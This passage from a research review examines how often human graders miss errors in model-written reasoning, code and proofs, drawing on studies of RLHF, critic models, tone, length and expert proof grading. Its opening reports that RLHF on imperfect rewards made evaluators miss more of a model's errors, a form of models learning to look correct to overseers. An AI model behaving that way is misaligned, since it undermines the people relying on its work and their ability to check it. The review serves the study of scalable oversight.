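Time and skill probably affect how many errors people miss. Before RLHF, Wen and colleagues' evaluators already missed 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs. But the time limits were the same before and after training, so they can't on their own explain why evaluators missed more errors afterward. An unlucky choice of evaluators can't easily explain the increase either, because most individuals got worse. Among reading evaluators, 71% made more errors after training with the task-specific reward model and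 76% after training with the general one. Nine of the ten programming evaluators also got worse, though the evidence there is weaker because the group was so small (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for both reading experiments).

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the untrained model's. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models. In the programming task they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the untrained model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's. The researchers had dismissed 10 of 45 reading evaluators and 10 of 20 programming evaluators after a practice round, for reasons such as carelessness, cheating or agreeing with whatever the model said.

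As a further control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 questions per task. The miss rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In programming, evaluators' confidence also matched their accuracy better. In reading, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". So the effect of training on the miss rate depends on what the training rewards.

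These controls do not rule out that style may persuade people more when they are rushed. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues varied the time limit or compared novices with experts on the same outputs.

Extra time would not solve the whole problem. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to write summaries of some aspect of a text, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Other people, who had no time limit and were told to be thorough, then listed everything wrong with a summary. They found the planted flaw only 27% of the time.

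Programmers also missed planted errors when they had plenty of time. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid some contractors to plant bugs in model-written code and others to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than AI models did.

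The researchers say this happened mainly because reviewers made too few comments, but also because they sometimes lacked the specialised knowledge needed and some bugs were very hard to spot. Reviewers may have commented too little partly because they were reluctant to object, which more time would not fix. In both studies the flaws were deliberately hard to find, so people would probably miss fewer ordinary errors. In the code study, for example, contractors who planted a bug were asked to confirm that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

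### Model-written critiques and their false alarms

Both teams tested whether people find more errors if a model first lists possible problems. Saunders and colleagues showed people eight model-written criticisms of each summary, which they could accept, edit or ignore. With this help, people missed the planted flaw 55% of the time, compared with 73% without it.

The person who had planted the flaw judged whether each criticism was valid. The share judged valid was 73% without help and 71% with it. People made more criticisms with help, and the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, so false alarms can increase even when the valid share is stable.

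Most of the additional criticisms were minor, and many concerned something the summary had left out. People working alone found something to criticise in 54% of ordinary model-written summaries, and people with help did in 78%. People with help also rated these summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. These summaries had no answer key, so the lower ratings could reflect either better detection or a greater readiness to complain.

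McAleese and colleagues trained a critic model, CriticGPT, with RLHF. This could have rewarded it for complaints that merely sounded convincing, but the planted bugs gave the people rating its critiques known errors to check for. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only in the folder "/safedir", and tested whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT's review included the valid point that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the test. The review also included an objection that the program could only read files, although the task did not require writing to them.

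Some of CriticGPT's complaints were trivial, and others described bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques were more likely to mention the planted bug but also more likely to contain these complaints, just as lowering a grader's threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but also made more trivial or invented complaints. They made fewer of these than CriticGPT did by itself because they removed many of its suggestions. McAleese and colleagues did not test which balance between missed bugs and false complaints would be best for training a model.

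They also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated as flawless. When CriticGPT identified a problem, someone reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated answers previously rated flawless without seeing a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. Part of the gap may come from selection, since CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers, and a persuasive critique may also have made reviewers harsher.

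The critiques did not significantly improve contractors' accuracy on difficult competition programming problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either one, and their accuracy fell as the problems got harder. The researchers had sampled the model many times to get correct solutions to the hard problems, and the critic, with far less computing time, could not find the bugs in the incorrect ones.

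## Missing premises, confident tone and length, 2025 and 2026

The tone, structure and mistakes of the models that Wen and colleagues trained all changed together, so it's hard to say which change led evaluators to accept more errors. Other researchers have varied these features more or less separately. Most of their readers were students or members of the public, and much of the material was not mathematical. But most of these experiments also recorded how people judged correct items, which can help show whether readers became worse at finding errors or just less willing to object.

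### Missing premises in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one item: a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the model.

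Some of the reasoning chains were clean, and others had one planted error. The researchers created omissions by deleting a sentence that a model had judged important to the verdict, then editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They created contradictions by reversing a claim so that it conflicted with an earlier sentence, and fabrications by adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

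Suppose an item shows a man taking another customer's umbrella from a café. The steps in an error-free chain would be that he takes the umbrella, that it belongs to someone else, and that he is therefore acting wrongly. An omission would be leaving out whose umbrella it is, a contradiction would be later calling it his own, and a fabrication might be mentioning the owner shouting at him when the picture shows no such person.

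| Reasoning chain | Flagged | Miss rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 60.6% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 31.0% | 1.5 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 33.7% | 1.4 |
| Clean | 15.5% (false alarms) | | |

The d′ values again assume bell curves of equal width. Readers were about half as good at telling chains with omissions from clean chains as at telling chains with contradictions from clean ones. Unless they got better at spotting omissions, they would have had to flag about 40% of the clean chains to catch 69% of the omissions.

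This comparison is more reliable than the one in PRMBench, where each volunteer graded only three error types. Park and colleagues assigned readers at random, with roughly 200 for each kind of chain, so the contradictions are unlikely to have gone to more careful readers by chance. Each kind of chain also appeared in about 100 different scenarios, so a few hard items can't explain the gap.

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a fabrication by comparing a sentence with the picture, because in both cases the faulty words are on the page. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the verdict depends on and then notice that it is missing from the chain.

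Smoothing the transitions between steps probably made the omissions harder to see. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who diagnosed errors in model-written reasoning complained of "abrupt jumps" between steps. When an omission leaves such a jump, readers may notice it even if they can't say what is missing.

### Were some of the omissions harmless?

Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing sentence too obvious to mention. If so, some of the 60.6% are not misses.

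Harmless omissions could explain the whole difference between how often readers flagged omissions and contradictions only if about 55% of the omissions were harmless. This estimate assumes that readers flagged harmless omissions as often as clean chains (15.5%) and harmful ones as often as contradictions (69.0%), given an overall rate of 39.4% for omissions.

That share seems too high, given the researchers' own checks. Two annotators examined 120 altered chains, 40 of each type, and confirmed the intended error in 115 (95.8%). Even if the other five were all omissions, 35 of the 40 omissions would be real. The researchers also report that their main results held when they excluded borderline omissions.

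However, the annotators were checking for a particular error, which may have made them stricter about omissions than an ordinary reader would be. People also disagreed most about omissions when they checked the clean chains. I would guess harmless shortcuts account for part of the gap but not most of it.

Another possibility is that readers noticed a missing premise but did not think of it as a "factual or logical error". Park and colleagues' tests on AI models give this some support. A model asked the same question as the human readers flagged 31% of the omissions and 20% of the clean chains. Given definitions of the three error types, it flagged 79% of the omissions and still 20% of the clean chains. Its ability to tell omissions from clean chains, measured as d′, rose from about 0.35 to 1.65.

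When a third prompt told the model to check specifically for missing premises, it flagged 90% of the omissions but also half of the clean chains, so d′ fell to about 1.3. The researchers did not try different instructions on people. If people respond as the model did, defining omissions for graders could help them catch many more, while telling them to look for missing premises might mostly produce more false alarms.

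Missing omissions matters because they may also be the most common errors. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled unaltered moral reasoning from six models and found omissions more often than contradictions or fabrications. Similarly, the ROSCOE experts found far more missing steps than arithmetic errors in model-written solutions.

### Readers objected more when they disliked the verdict

Half of the chains ended in a verdict that matched the label in the researchers' source data, and the other half ended in the opposite verdict. Readers flagged every kind of chain more often when its verdict contradicted the label.

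| Reasoning chain | Flagged, verdict right | Flagged, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Fabrication | 51% | 78% |
| Clean | 4% | 27% |

Readers accepted 69% of the omissions when the verdict was right and 52% when it was wrong. Their false-alarm rate was also higher when the verdict was wrong, at 27% compared with 4%, so most of the change seems to be in how readily they objected. This pattern looks much like the belief bias that psychologists found with syllogisms.

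The verdict may also have changed how well readers detected omissions, and surprisingly, they seemed to do better when it was right. For omissions, d′ in the table is about 1.3 with a right verdict and 0.6 with a wrong one. The higher figure depends on the 4% false-alarm rate, which represents only about four readers. If the true rate were 10%, which is within the margin of error, d′ would be about 0.8.

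The 27% may also not all have been false alarms. If a chain reaches a verdict most people reject, a reader who looks for a weak premise may well find one, even though the researchers classed the chain as clean. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where a wrong final answer always means the chain contains an error.

The figures for right verdicts better match the case of a flawed solution with a correct final answer, where the grader gets no such warning. When the verdict was right, readers missed more than two-thirds of the omissions and almost half of the contradictions and fabrications.

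### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Hedged versions used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems", neutral ones used "likely" or "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely", "obvious" or "without doubt". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average. This avoids a problem in Hosking and colleagues' 2023 experiment, where cautious outputs also tended to be shorter.

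Readers flagged 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The researchers describe these figures as averages over the three error types, but they almost certainly include the clean chains too. They average 46%, which is close to the average flag rate with clean chains included (about 48%) and well below the average for the errors alone (about 58%).

A lower figure could therefore mean more misses, fewer false alarms, or both. The next table starts from the rates for all tones combined, which average close to the neutral figure, and shows two ways the overall flag rate could fall to 40.5%.

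| | False-alarm rate | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tones together | 15.5% | 42% |
| Confident tone, if only willingness to flag fell | 11% | 50% |
| Confident tone, if only ability fell | 15.5% | 51% |

Under either explanation, confident wording would raise the miss rate by eight or nine points. The two explanations differ mainly in the false-alarm rate, and the experiment was too small to distinguish them that way. If the groups were equal in size, about 67 people read a clean chain in each tone, so the difference between 11% and 15.5% is three people.

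Park and colleagues say that the effect of tone was largest for omissions. If readers had simply become more reluctant to flag anything, the flag rates for all three error types should have fallen by about eight points each. A much larger fall for omissions would suggest that confident wording also made gaps harder to notice. But with about 67 omissions in each tone, each rate has a margin of error of around 12 points, so the result doesn't settle the question.

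Tone hardly affected how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. Average trust was 2.70 out of 7 for both neutral and confident chains, and 2.56 for hedged ones. So although readers reported fewer errors in confidently worded reasoning, the wording doesn't seem to have improved their overall opinion of the model.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer effect of tone on trust. People read a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the estimates rose with each level of confidence.

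The unsure explanations often differed in content as well as tone, because they gave reasons for doubt. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the model correctly answers that they have the same velocity. The unsure version adds that they might move in different directions. This is a bad argument, but it gives the reader a specific reason to doubt the answer. Park and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the marker words.

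Tone can be a useful cue to whether an answer is correct. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that readers would be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones if explanations sounded unsure when the model's internal probabilities were low and confident when they were high. Hedging could therefore help a step grader decide where to look, if the model hedges where it is more likely to be wrong.

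### Are longer explanations harder to check?

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested 24 people, mostly professionals, on 15 items adapted from a well-known test of critical thinking, each paired with a model's analysis and yes-or-no conclusion. In one item, a passage describes freedom of speech as essential to democracy, and the question is whether it must assume that this has not always been so. The model's answer is no, on the grounds that the passage is about modern society and does not depend on any claim about the past.

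Eight of the responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning unchanged and inserted an error in the conclusion. They divided the responses into three groups by length. The table gives the estimates from their statistical model, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Length | Wrong responses caught | Correct responses accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 71% (53–85%) | −0.1 |
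| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) | 0.3 |

The miss rate was therefore 75% for short responses, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. People flagged slightly more of the correct short responses than of the wrong ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. The false-alarm rate was lowest for medium responses, so people did not catch more errors there just by flagging responses indiscriminately.

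Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence is weak. The intervals for wrong responses overlap, and the three length groups contain only seven wrong responses in total. Each item also appeared at only one length, so the result would look the same if the medium group happened to contain the most obvious wrong conclusion. The researchers adjusted for differences between questions, but no adjustment can fully separate length from difficulty in this design.

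The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, so even the longest were short compared with many mathematical solutions. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well graders catch errors on the third page of a proof.

The reasoning in these responses was sound and only the conclusion was wrong, so a reader could find the error by checking whether the last line followed from the rest. Some did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Yet people missed about half or more of these errors at every length. Friedman and colleagues asked only for a verdict on the whole response. A step grader has to mark the last line separately, which might make such a switch easier to notice.

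Steyvers and colleagues handled length better, because they showed different people the same question with different explanations. In this part of their study, 179 people each judged 40 answers to general-knowledge or academic questions. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for the short ones. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

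People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long explanations. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one got the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations (d′ of about 0.1) and 57% with none (about 0.2), compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the two results may be due to chance.

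Longer text made readers more willing to believe an answer without making them better at checking it. It didn't clearly make them worse at checking either, but they had little room to get worse because most of them lacked the knowledge to answer the questions. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

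### Full reasoning and summaries for exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used material closer to a step grader's work. The researchers took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges and recruited people who had finished high school but probably could not solve them. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of which were correct.

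The study had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, one also saw the model's full reasoning, and one saw a summary of that reasoning. The other two saw explanations written afterwards, one group's arguing for the answer and the other's arguing for both sides. The miss and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the researchers' accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
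|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 53% | 39% |
| Full reasoning | 55% | 24% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 52% | 35% |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 32% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning instead of the answer alone made them accept 15 percentage points more of the correct answers but only about two points more of the wrong ones. Their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones therefore improved slightly, with d′ rising from about 0.2 to 0.6. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five points.

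Each rate comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of five or even ten points could be chance. The comparison most relevant to length is between full reasoning and summaries. People missed about as many wrong answers with either, but rejected fewer correct answers when they saw the full reasoning. Length may not be the cause, because full reasoning also differs from summaries in content. For instance, it may include an approach the model tried and abandoned.

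The miss rates are weak evidence about trained graders, because the researchers deliberately chose people who could not check the answers, and guessing would have been right half the time. The study still suggests that length may matter less than whether the extra text gives a reader anything to check.

Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* also reported being overloaded by long reasoning chains. Some started looking for errors in the plan, others in key assumptions or repeated passages. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes evaluators who relied more on fluency and form as their tasks became denser. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms from round to round, so the density of the text may not have been the cause.

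### Solutions shown one step at a time

If long text is hard to check because readers lose track of it, a better layout might help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 undergraduates who checked solutions to grade-school word problems. Every solution had four to seven steps, and the students had no time limit.

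One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive displays that showed the solution as highlighted text revealed one step at a time, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram with arrows between the quantities. These displays also summarised the problem and gave each variable its own colour. Each student judged ten solutions and named the wrong step in any they rejected.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Possible miss rate |
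|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 18–29% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 10–22% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 8–19% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 5–16% |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. The last column shows the range of possible miss rates, which depends on how students judged the one correct solution. The ranges for ordinary text and the diagram do not overlap, so students with the diagram must have missed fewer errors. It is harder to tell whether they also raised more false alarms, because each student judged only one correct solution.

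The large improvement in locating errors suggests that the displays made students better at checking, not just more inclined to reject solutions. A student who only rejected more solutions would still have to guess which of the four to seven steps was wrong. The study can't show whether the colours, the summary or the step-by-step presentation caused the improvement.

The result for ordinary text is worrying for anyone collecting first-error labels. If 66.1% is the share of rejected solutions in which students named the right step, these undergraduates found the actual error in only about half of the wrong solutions, even though they were checking arithmetic meant for children. In the rest, they either accepted the solution or blamed the wrong step.

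Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, location and response time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. Their separate comparisons of ordinary text with each display have different values and favour the displays for verdicts and location, but the displays did not significantly reduce response time.

This experiment also came close to answering the main question about error types. Each student saw nine wrong solutions, each with a different planted error, including a calculation error, a wrong operator, a misused formula, a contradictory step and a missing step. These overlap with arithmetic slips, sign errors, false lemmas and omissions, and the same students judged all of them in problems of similar difficulty.

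Zhou and colleagues chart the results by error type, but they report no test of whether students missed some types more often than others. Such a test could be run on the individual answers, since each student judged every type. They test only whether the displays differed within each type, and none of these differences was significant. With about 31 students per display and one example of each type per student, a real difference of 20 points could easily go undetected.

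### How much of this applies to mathematics?

Park and colleagues' ranking of which errors readers found easy or hard to spot probably applies to mathematics better than the exact rates do. Comparing two lines, or noticing that something is missing, is a similar task whether the text is about umbrellas or integers. People's scores for contradictions and missing prerequisites in PRMBench also support this, though less firmly.

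Some missing premises should be easier to catch in mathematics than in moral arguments, at least for graders who think to test for them. If a proof divides by x without saying that x is not zero, the grader can try x = 0 and see that the step fails. No such test shows whether an argument about an umbrella needed to mention its owner. Testing values would not help with the argument about multiples of 3 that Weber's mathematicians disagreed about, because its conclusion has no exceptions.

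Grading step by step could lower or raise the miss rate for omissions. It makes the grader ask where each line came from, which helps reveal gaps. But a missing premise has no line of its own to mark, so the grader has to mark the next line that needed it, and that line may be true. Park and colleagues asked about the reasoning as a whole, so a reader who vaguely sensed that something was missing could say yes without choosing a line.

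In mathematics, tone may matter mainly through words like "clearly" and "obviously". Hedges such as "perhaps" are rare in proofs, but these confident words are common, and writers tend to use them where they leave out a reason. Park and colleagues report the strongest effect for this combination of confident wording and omission. None of these studies tested it on proofs, but researchers could easily do so by adding or deleting "clearly" before an unsupported step.

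Length is harder to vary on its own, because shortening a proof usually means removing some of its reasons. A grader who rejects the short version may be objecting to a real gap. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to plant the same error in both versions, keep every necessary step in each, and lengthen one only with harmless material, such as restatements or worked examples.

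## Expert graders and full AI proofs, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, AI systems were writing complete proofs for olympiad and university problems, and researchers were recruiting mathematicians to grade them. Many of these problems ask only for a proof, so graders can't compare a final answer with a key, as they often can with school problems. If they overlook an error, they won't have a wrong answer to alert them to it. Pandit and colleagues class 78.5% of the solutions in Hard2Verify as open-ended in this way.

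Researchers therefore relied more on second opinions from other experts or AI reviewers. These opinions show how often experts disagree about a proof, but rarely which expert was right. None of the projects described here reports how often experts missed each type of error.

### Missing cases in tidy proofs

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe a proof by OpenAI's model o3 that looks complete. The task was to find every increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model tried functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, checked that it meets every condition, and gave it as the only solution. The answer is right, but the proof never rules out functions whose graphs aren't straight lines.

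Pandit and colleagues give a subtler example from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The problem asks for all real numbers α such that the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 tried to prove that no other numbers work by writing α as an integer m plus a fractional part β, but it considered only odd m with β of at least 2/3. An expert noticed that the proof ignores even m with β below 1/3.

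The number 2.1 belongs to this missing case. For k from 1 to 9, ⌊2.1k⌋ is 2k, so the sum up to n is n(n + 1), a multiple of n. At n = 10, the last term is 21 instead of 20 and the sum is 111, which is not a multiple of 10. So 2.1 fails, as the theorem predicts. The same thing happens for any even m and any β between 0 and 1. When nβ first reaches 1, the sum is one more than a multiple of n. The AI proof omits this case, which takes only a line or two to prove. A grader who tests numbers like 2.1 will see that the theorem holds for them, but the test won't reveal the gap in the proof.

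The AI verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step. It also accepted an invalid inference by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. For example, x² + 1 and 2x are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. Experts caught both errors. Pandit and colleagues chose these examples to show where an AI verifier fails, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts miss errors.

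The Hard2Verify guidelines specify which steps graders should mark when a case is missing. If the whole proof leaves out a case, graders mark the last step. If an intermediate result leaves one out, they mark the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it. When a proof claims that one case follows "by a similar argument" to another, graders have to check that the argument carries over. Without shared rules, two graders could notice the same missing case but mark different steps.

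### Two experts and the first wrong step

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured how often experts mark different lines. They built a training set called TOME-Math from 2,118 textbooks and tested models on 300 exercises in six university subjects. An AI reviewer graded the solutions. To check the reviewer, one expert labelled 600 solutions, and a second independently labelled 180 of them. The experts had doctorates in mathematics or comparable qualifications, and saw a reference solution but not the AI reviewer's verdict.

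The two experts agreed on whether to accept a solution in 89.4% of the 180 cases, with a kappa of 0.771. This is much higher than the kappa for correct-answer solutions in Uesato and colleagues' project, mainly because Fang and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that their AI reviewer doubted or rejected. With that mix, chance alone would have produced only about 54% agreement.

The experts agreed much less about where a solution went wrong. When both rejected it, they named the same first wrong step in 52.8% of cases (95% interval 43% to 62%) and were at most one step apart in 76.9%.

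These figures put a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, because when two experts give different answers, at least one of their labels is wrong.

| Question | Experts agreed | Minimum share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the solution acceptable? | 89.4% | 5% |
| Which step is the first wrong one? | 52.8% | 24% |
| The same, treating neighbouring steps as equal | 76.9% | 12% |

The true shares could be higher, because experts who agree can both be wrong. But some disagreements over neighbouring steps may be trivial. If a solution had no numbered steps, software split it at blank lines, which could divide a single argument into two steps.

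Larger disagreements matter more for training. If one expert marks a false lemma in step 4 and the other marks no error until step 7, the second expert has labeled the false lemma as correct. But the same two labels could arise if step 4 were correct and the first expert had marked it wrong by mistake.

Experts may also see the same errors but disagree about which ones count. Fang and colleagues asked experts for the first "substantive" error and told them to ignore harmless slips. In *AdvancedMathBench*, experts instead read each proof to the end and distinguish recoverable errors, which a small correction would fix, from fatal ones, which invalidate the whole argument. AI proofs often contain a minor slip before the serious failure, and a first-error label might record only the slip.

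The TOME-Math audit could not find errors that both experts missed, because a third expert looked only at solutions where the two disagreed or where either had low confidence or thought the solution impossible to judge. Only one expert read the other 420 solutions, except for any that the first expert was unsure about.

### Experts disagree about what kind of error it is

Fang and colleagues' experts also assigned each rejected solution to a category, such as false claim, invalid inference, missing hypothesis, misuse of a theorem, incomplete proof, or algebraic or numerical error. The published results break the labels down by subject and by how many AI reviews found no error, but not by category. Even a breakdown by category would count only the errors that experts found, as in ROSCOE.

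Such a breakdown might also depend on who classified the errors. For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote 77 research-level problems and graded AI solutions to their own problems. They gave each solution one of four progress scores and marked any faulty logic, invented results, calculation errors or conceptual misunderstandings, as well as achievements such as useful insights. When different judges graded the same solutions in a small test, they agreed on the progress score about 90% of the time but less consistently on the errors and achievements.

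### Review rounds and double grading

Every solution in Hard2Verify went through an initial grading and three rounds of review. Of the 52 graders, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. Graders had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. This is far more care than most step labels get, and it probably lowered the miss rate.

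Pandit and colleagues do not report how many errors the reviewers found that the first grader had missed. If the project's records include the labels from each round, researchers could compare the first labels with the final ones to calculate a miss rate for a single expert. They could also sort the misses by type, since the graders had to document each error. These rates would still be minimums, because they would leave out any error missed in all four rounds.

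*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) used double grading instead. Five experts with olympiad or similar experience scored the 435 AI solutions to 145 competition problems in its dataset, ProofBench, from 0 to 7, and 41% of the solutions went to more than one expert. The experts' scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Like Hard2Verify, the paper does not report how many errors one expert missed and another caught.

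A one-point difference can hide a missed omission, as a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows. One step of the reference solution starts from two equations:

r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0.

The solution concludes that b and c are both zero. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (r₁ − r₂)b = 0, which forces b to be zero only if r₁ and r₂ are different. If both were 1, then b = 1 and c = −1 would satisfy the equations. The problem guarantees that r₁ and r₂ differ, so a grader can easily supply this reason without noticing that the proof omits it.

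The marking scheme for this problem deducts one point if a proof doesn't use r₁ ≠ r₂. An expert who overlooks the omission would award 7 instead of 6. ProofBench's agreement figure counts these two scores as agreeing, although only the expert who awarded 6 caught the error.

Marking schemes like this one probably help experts find omissions, because the schemes list conditions to look for. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high quality. A scheme is less helpful when a proof takes a different route, because the conditions that proof needs may not be on the list. Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the schemes as a guide, not a checklist, and to give credit for valid alternatives.

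### An inequality that looks right

Luong and colleagues also created IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, and had experts score solutions by 14 AI models. They compared the experts' scores with those of an automatic grader that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that the automatic grader could find nuances that human graders might overlook, but they give no count of such cases.

They do describe an invalid inference that they consider easy to overlook. A solution involving four positive numbers had two true inequalities:

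x + y + z + t ≥ 4⁴√(xyzt) and 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt.

It concluded that 8·⁴√(xyzt) ≥ xyzt. Doubling the first inequality gives 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ 8·⁴√(xyzt), and the second gives 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. Two lower bounds on the same quantity don't establish which bound is larger. For example, 5 is greater than both 1 and 3, but 1 is not greater than 3.

The conclusion is false for the numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1. Their sum is 14 and their product is 20. Both starting inequalities hold, because 14 is more than 8.5 and 28 is more than 20. But 8 × ⁴√20 is about 16.9, which is less than 20.

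Testing the conclusion with four equal numbers would not reveal the error, because 8(xyzt)^(1/4) then equals 2(x + y + z + t), which makes the conclusion the same as the second inequality. This is a natural test because many symmetric inequalities are tightest when all the numbers are equal. The automatic grader often missed errors of this kind.

### How often people can name the flaw

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people with expertise in a subject can say what is wrong with an argument, to provide a baseline for AI models. An AI model judged whether each person's description matched the error that other experts had recorded. The table shows some of the results.

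| Material | Readers | Flawed items | Recorded error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 160 | 34% |
| Arguments about a computer program, wrong verdict | Programmers | 633 | 60% |
| Arguments about a computer program, right verdict but wrong reasons | Programmers | 314 | 26% |
| Sentences from answers about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 39 | 85% |

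The two kinds of argument about whether a program is correct are the most relevant to proofs. Readers named the recorded flaw in 60% of cases when the verdict was wrong, but in only 26% when the verdict was right and the reasons were wrong. Someone grading a flawed proof of a true theorem is in the second situation. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment on moral reasoning also missed more errors when the verdict was right.

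The 26% probably understates how many flaws readers noticed. The experts often disagreed about these arguments, so a reader could describe a real flaw other than the recorded one. The set contained no sound arguments, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

For the medical answers, Recchia and colleagues also report an F1 score for telling sound answers from flawed ones. The clinician scored 0.55, only slightly better than the 0.44 a reader would have scored by accepting every answer. The F1 score doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from missed flaws and how much from false alarms.

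Recchia and colleagues had no human baseline for mathematics or science, so they instead gave o3 the correct and flawed versions of each solution and asked it to identify the first error. It identified the recorded error in 91% of the mathematics solutions and 79% of the science ones. The location of the first error is apparently not always clear, even with a correct version for comparison.

### Errors that survived human checking

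None of the AI-proof projects described above reports a proof that its experts accepted and later had to reject. The clearest evidence of accepted errors comes from reasoning written by people. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examined P-FOLIO, a public set of logic problems with human-written, step-by-step derivations. P-FOLIO's creators had people cross-check the derivations and used a logic solver for some of the complex inference rules.

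Ansari and Liza had an AI model translate the steps into formal logic, then used the solver Z3 to test whether each one followed from the premises it cited. Of the 1,305 steps tested, 230 did not follow. When they gave Z3 all of the problem's premises, 191 of those 230 did. These omissions are mild because the problem contained the needed premise and the writer only failed to cite it. In one derivation, the writer concluded that a German politician had belonged to two parliaments but cited only the premise about the parliaments, not the premise that he was a German politician.

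The researchers examined the other 39 steps by hand. They attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to faulty translation and 7 to errors in the dataset's formal annotations. One of the reasoning errors starts from the premise that the Harry Styles song "As It Was" is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that the song is neither.

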